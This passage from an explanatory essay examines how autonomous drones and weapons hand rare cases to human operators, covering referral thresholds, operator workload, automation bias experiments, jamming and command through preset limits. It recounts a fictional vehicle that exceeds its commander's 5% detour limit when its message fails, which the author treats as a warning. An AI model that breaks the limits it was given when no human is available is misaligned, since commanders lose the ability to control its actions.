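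The office's oversight list also shrank, for several reasons, from 265 programmes in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025. With 45 posts, that is about four programmes per post, up from three. The workload per post has grown less than the cut in posts suggests, largely because the office oversees 92 fewer programmes. GAO concluded that the changes had reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing even for the 173 that remain.

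Former officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* expected the cut to speed up fielding but risk the loss of independent oversight. Some tests can probably go faster without that loss. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended adapting test safety rules to unmanned systems, since a crash doesn't kill a crew. The towboat captain's experience suggests such rules should still protect people nearby.

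Faster approval matters most for rare situations, because a short test can show that a drone often misses but will seldom show that it attacks tanks its own side has captured. GAO asked whether Congress should explicitly require the test office to oversee programmes on the fast-track buying route. The office doesn't currently cover most of them.

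## Handing rare cases to a human

No test programme can cover every rare situation, so designers often leave the difficult cases to a person. The machine handles the cases its software rates as high-confidence and refers the rest to an operator. This works only if the software refers the right cases, the radio link holds, and the operator has enough time, practice and information to do better than the machine.

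### The referral rule

The machine acts if the software's confidence in its answer is above a threshold, and otherwise refers the case to the operator. The table shows the trade-off for 1,000 candidate targets, using invented figures.

| Threshold | Cases the machine handles | Errors among those cases | Cases referred | Operator time at two minutes a case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 23 | 0 | 0 |
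| 0.7 | 990 | 18 | 10 | 20 minutes |
| 0.9 | 950 | 10 | 50 | 100 minutes |
| 0.99 | 800 | 4 | 200 | 400 minutes |

Each increase in the table's threshold adds more referrals per error removed than the last. Raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 adds five referrals for every error removed, and raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 25.

Where to stop depends on what errors and referrals cost. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces the analysis of this trade to work that Chow published in 1970. If p is the probability that the machine is right, and the operator always answers correctly, the machine should act when:

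p > 1 − (cost of a referral ÷ cost of an error)

The confidence threshold for acting without a human is 0.99 if an error is 100 times as bad as a referral, and 0.9 if it is ten times as bad. Referrals take longer when operators are busy, which makes each one worse. The best threshold then falls, and the machine should handle more doubtful cases by itself.

The rule works well on familiar material. According to *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), Geifman and El-Yaniv cut the error rate on a standard image test to 2% in 2017 by letting the software answer for only 60% of the images. An answer counted as correct if the right label was among the software's five best guesses.

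In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a network to sort small photographs into ten classes. It misclassified 708 of 10,000 new photographs. Gogulapati used a separate set of 1,000 labelled photographs to choose a threshold that should keep the error rate among accepted answers below 5%, with 95% confidence. The best rule accepted about 85% of the test photographs, and 2.05% of those answers were wrong.

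By these figures, the rule missed about 174 errors and caught 534 among the 1,518 photographs it would refer. Those 534 were three quarters of all the errors and about a third of the referrals, so reviewing the referrals would have been a reasonable use of an operator's time. But the test covered only one network and one set of simple pictures, and the guarantee holds only if future pictures come from the same source as the 1,000 used to set the threshold.

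### Confident and wrong

An unfamiliar case can also receive high confidence, and then nobody refers it. Part of the reason is how classifiers calculate confidence. Many of them give each label a raw score and convert the scores into shares that add up to 100%. Suppose a clear picture of a tank gets 6 for "tank", 2 for "tractor" and 1 for "lorry". The standard conversion is:

confidence in "tank" = e⁶ ÷ (e⁶ + e² + e¹) ≈ 97.6%

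A tracked armoured ambulance, which the developers left out of the training data, might score 1, −3 and −4. The evidence for every label is much weaker than before, but the conversion depends only on the gaps between the scores, which haven't changed, so the software again reports 97.6% confidence that the object is a tank. Many unfamiliar objects get low confidence, but the calculation doesn't guarantee it.

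Designers could instead have the system refer anything that looks unlike its training data to a human. Gogulapati tested a simple version of this, based on how far a picture lies from typical examples of its class. Given one wrong answer and one right answer, this measure identified the wrong one 82% of the time, compared with 92% for measures of confidence. The comparison is weak evidence about unfamiliar objects, because every test photograph belonged to one of the ten classes the network had learned.

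Neither method would refer the captured tank to an operator, because the software correctly and confidently recognises it as a tank. Rare cases that are not referred can make up most of the remaining errors. In the worked example of rare situations, unseen cases caused 452 of the 551 errors in 100,000 engagements. Suppose a referral rule catches three quarters of the errors in familiar cases, as Gogulapati's did, but only a tenth of those in unseen cases, and operators correct everything they receive. About 432 errors would remain, 94% of them in unseen cases.

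A force could also send operators a random 1% of the confident cases. This would help it estimate how often the software is confidently wrong, but it would catch only one captured tank in a hundred. A fixed trigger, such as referring every tank within two kilometres of the morning's fighting regardless of the software's confidence, would do better, but someone would have to think of it in advance.

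### How many referrals an operator can handle

Suppose 50 drones each find 20 candidate targets an hour, and their software refers 5% of them:

50 × 20 × 5% = 50 referrals an hour

If 50 cases arrive each hour and each takes two minutes, one operator would clear 30 an hour and the backlog would grow by 20 every hour. After three hours, 60 cases would be waiting, and a new one would wait two hours for an answer.

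Two operators have enough time on average, but referrals arrive at irregular intervals. If they arrive at random and take two minutes on average, with wide variation, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about four and a half minutes before anyone looks at a case. A tank moving at 30 kilometres an hour would travel more than two kilometres in that time. A third operator cuts the average wait to about 27 seconds, but each operator would then be idle 44% of the time, and a manager looking for savings might well remove the third post.

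The formula also underestimates the peak workload, because difficult cases tend to occur together. If smoke drifts over the area where ten of the drones are searching and their referral rate rises to 30%, the total doubles to 100 referrals an hour, or 200 minutes of work.

The two minutes are an assumption, and a good display might reduce them. But a single operator clearing all 50 cases would have 72 seconds for each, without a break. The easiest way to keep up would be to accept whatever the software suggests.

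### Bainbridge's ironies

The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), long before armed drones had recognition software. A designer who considers people unreliable automates as much as possible, and then leaves the operator "to do the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". Bainbridge drew mainly on chemical plants and similar processes, with some examples from aircraft cockpits.

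The operator therefore gets the hardest tasks with the least practice. Control skills and knowledge of how the process behaves fade without use. When an operator has to take over, something has probably gone wrong, so the job needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had learned by running the process manually, and that later generations would lack this experience.

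An operator also needs to know what has been happening. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to step in quickly lacks this background and must decide with very little information. An operator who receives a still image from one of 50 drones is in a similar position.

An operator can't be relied on to watch the machine continuously. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people couldn't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Referral partly solves this problem, because an alert calls the operator to each referred case. But nobody is watching the cases that the machine handles with high confidence, and an operator who tried to watch them all would soon stop noticing anything unusual.

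Bainbridge suggested that operators stay in practice by taking manual control for a short period in each shift, or by training on simulators if that is impractical. A drone force could also have operators decide some ordinary cases from start to finish. But simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody knows about, so training has to teach general ways of solving problems. The most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely intervene.

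Bainbridge's paper argues from experience and earlier studies, not from an experiment on weapons. Its main points apply fairly directly to drones, though an operator who answers 50 referrals an hour gets plenty of practice with difficult cases. The paper is also easy to read as a list of human weaknesses. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues against specialists' tendency to treat variation in how people work as a fault to control, because few of their own solutions would work without it. For example, an operator might depart from procedure to phone a neighbouring unit about a suspicious tank.

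### Experiments on following AI advice

Operators may also accept a machine's output when other evidence contradicts it, a tendency called automation bias. The opposite tendency, rejecting a machine's advice even when it is reliable, is called algorithm aversion.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to tell friendly military aircraft from enemy ones by features such as tail shape. After five practice rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft in each of ten rounds. In most rounds they then received advice, randomly right or wrong, and could change their answer. The instructions attributed the advice to either an AI or a human analyst, and described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.

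The probability of switching an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a middling background, and 16% for those with the most. A little knowledge may make people rely on AI more, while a lot may make them more careful. The 16% is less certain than the other figures because few people scored near the top, and only 25 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

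Switching isn't always a mistake, since some of the advice was right. The participants were poor at the task, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, when guessing would give 2.5, so many had good reason to take advice. The results are better evidence about who relies on AI than about how often trained operators would make errors by following it.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture.

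| | Cadets | General public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of all rounds compared | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, when the AI's advice was wrong, after statistical adjustment | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to the AI's correct answer, as a share of all rounds compared | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely to make an error by following the AI. They also switched nearly twice as often when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested, whereas the public hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers. This is encouraging, because operators should rely more on better-tested systems.

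The true rate of what Kahn and colleagues call algorithm aversion is probably much lower than the 44% in the last row. They describe selecting cases in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But the analysis contains 516 rounds, almost as many as the 524 or so that should have included any AI advice (236 cadets with five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four of nine conditions). It therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet, and keeping an answer in those rounds isn't aversion.

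The difference in automation bias looks more solid, but its cause is unclear. The cadets had training in AI and military decisions, but they also took the test in 2025, three years after the public did, when people had much more experience with AI. Cadets aren't serving operators, and nobody's life depended on their answers. The test also couldn't measure failures to act when the AI gives no warning, the failures that matter when software classifies a captured tank with high confidence.

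Participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice. A weapon's display would more likely show the software's suggestion first, which could make it harder for operators to judge the picture independently. Asking operators to answer first might help, but it takes time that an overloaded operator doesn't have.

More accurate software may not help either. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more errors from automation bias when a machine was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An operator who has seen the software identify 500 tanks correctly has little reason to check the next one carefully.

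### When nobody can answer

Jamming cuts the link to the operator in the places where difficult cases are most likely. Suppose 30 of the 50 hourly referrals come from near the front, where the link works 40% of the time, and 20 from quieter areas, where it works 95% of the time. On average, 18 referrals from near the front and one from the quieter areas would go unanswered, which is 38% of the total. A test far from the front would give an estimate of only 5% unanswered.

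If a drone holds fire whenever a referral goes unanswered, the army loses some targets but avoids the mistakes the drone would have made by guessing. The greater danger is in cases where the software identifies a target with high confidence. If it may attack those targets without approval, it will continue to do so during jamming, and an operator who learns that friendly troops have captured an enemy tank can no longer stop the drone from attacking it.

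A short warning time has the same effect, even with a perfect link. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second that comes into view 20 kilometres away arrives in about 67 seconds, so a two-minute review would finish too late. A person can press a button in that time, as the Patriot crew did before the loss of the Tornado, but can rarely gather information that the machine lacks.

An operator can therefore be unavailable for different reasons, and the remedies differ. More staff would shorten the queue but wouldn't restore a jammed link, and a better link wouldn't help an operator who has only a minute to respond to a missile.

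### Approving every strike

The most cautious position is that a person should approve each attack, however confident the software is. Its great advantage over referral is that the decision about the captured tank goes to an operator, who may know that it was captured. If the link fails, the drone doesn't attack. It is also clear who made the decision.

This protection requires more people. If the 50 drones proposed attacking one in ten of their 1,000 candidates, operators would have 100 proposals to review each hour, which would take 200 minutes. That would require at least four operators, and more to keep the waits short.

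The main objection is that approval can become a formality. If nearly all the proposals are correct, automation bias is likely to grow, and a tired operator may approve the captured tank along with the rest. An army that insists on approval also cannot use its drones where jamming is constant, unless it accepts that they will hold fire.

"Meaningful human control", the standard many campaigners favour, is broader than approval. Hepworth and colleagues, who criticise the standard, identify four common elements: trained operators with clear information, a way to intervene in time, a predictable and well-tested system, and accountability throughout the system's life. The UN's expert group now prefers the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which gives states more room to disagree about what a situation requires.

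Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, objects that meaningful human control implies more supervision than many existing weapons receive. Some guided missiles, for example, allow no human override after launch. He is defending a policy that his own Pentagon office rewrote, but the observation is fair. The argument is weaker for drones that search for hours, because much more can change during their flight than during a missile's short one.

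### Command through limits set beforehand

Hepworth and colleagues propose "meaningful human command" instead. They base it on mission command, a practice with roots in the nineteenth-century Prussian army. A commander states a mission's purpose and limits, and subordinates work out how to achieve it. Under their proposal, the human makes the important decisions before the link fails, and the machine acts within them. In an earlier proposal, Devitt compared such instructions to the directives patients write in advance about their medical care.

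This has clear advantages in war because it doesn't depend on a continuous link that an enemy can attack, and it lets one commander direct many machines. Armies already hold commanders responsible for the orders they give to people they can't watch.

In a fictional example, Hepworth and colleagues describe an unmanned ground vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier to hospital. The commander chooses a partly hidden route and orders the vehicle to report back with a recommendation if a change would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle sends a message, detects that the message hasn't got through, and takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour partway through.

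Hepworth and colleagues present this as good initiative, and for an ambulance it probably is. But it also shows how a system can exceed its limits just when no human is available. A commander can approve a detour afterwards, but later approval doesn't undo a wrongful attack. A drone ordered to destroy tanks might follow one into a village if it treated its search area as flexible.

Commanders could reduce this danger by separating limits the machine may relax from limits it must never break, and by using a run-time monitor to enforce the strict ones. Even strict limits wouldn't protect the captured tank if it fell within them, so commanding through limits works best when they are narrow enough that little can change before the drone finishes.

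### Delegation where speed requires it

Some attacks leave no time for approval or new orders. Bainbridge concluded that a process that can fail within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, whatever the investment, and that the process should not be built if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Missile defence is the clearest military case. The US Navy has had the Phalanx gun since 1980. Operators normally control it directly, but they can switch it to automatic mode if more threats approach than a person can track and engage. According to Horowitz, Phalanx has operated safely for decades, including recently against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea.

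A person still decides when to switch the mode on, but not whether to fire at each object. Horowitz considers this sufficient human judgment and would extend the principle to offensive use in some conditions. He imagines a later version of the Collaborative Combat Aircraft that searches for enemy bombers in an active war zone and fires when it identifies them. As a rule of thumb, he considers autonomy easier to justify on a "cleaner" battlefield. An autonomous tank would be among the hardest weapons to build and test because it could encounter so many targets and circumstances.

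The main reply is that needing a fast decision doesn't make the decision accurate. The Patriot needed its automatic mode against missiles, but the same urgency made it harder to stop when it misidentified friendly aircraft. Speed is also sometimes a choice, since an army hunting tanks over farmland can often wait. It may lose the tank, and many more if the enemy's drones don't wait, but commanders can weigh that military risk before launch, unlike a ship's crew with 67 seconds to decide.
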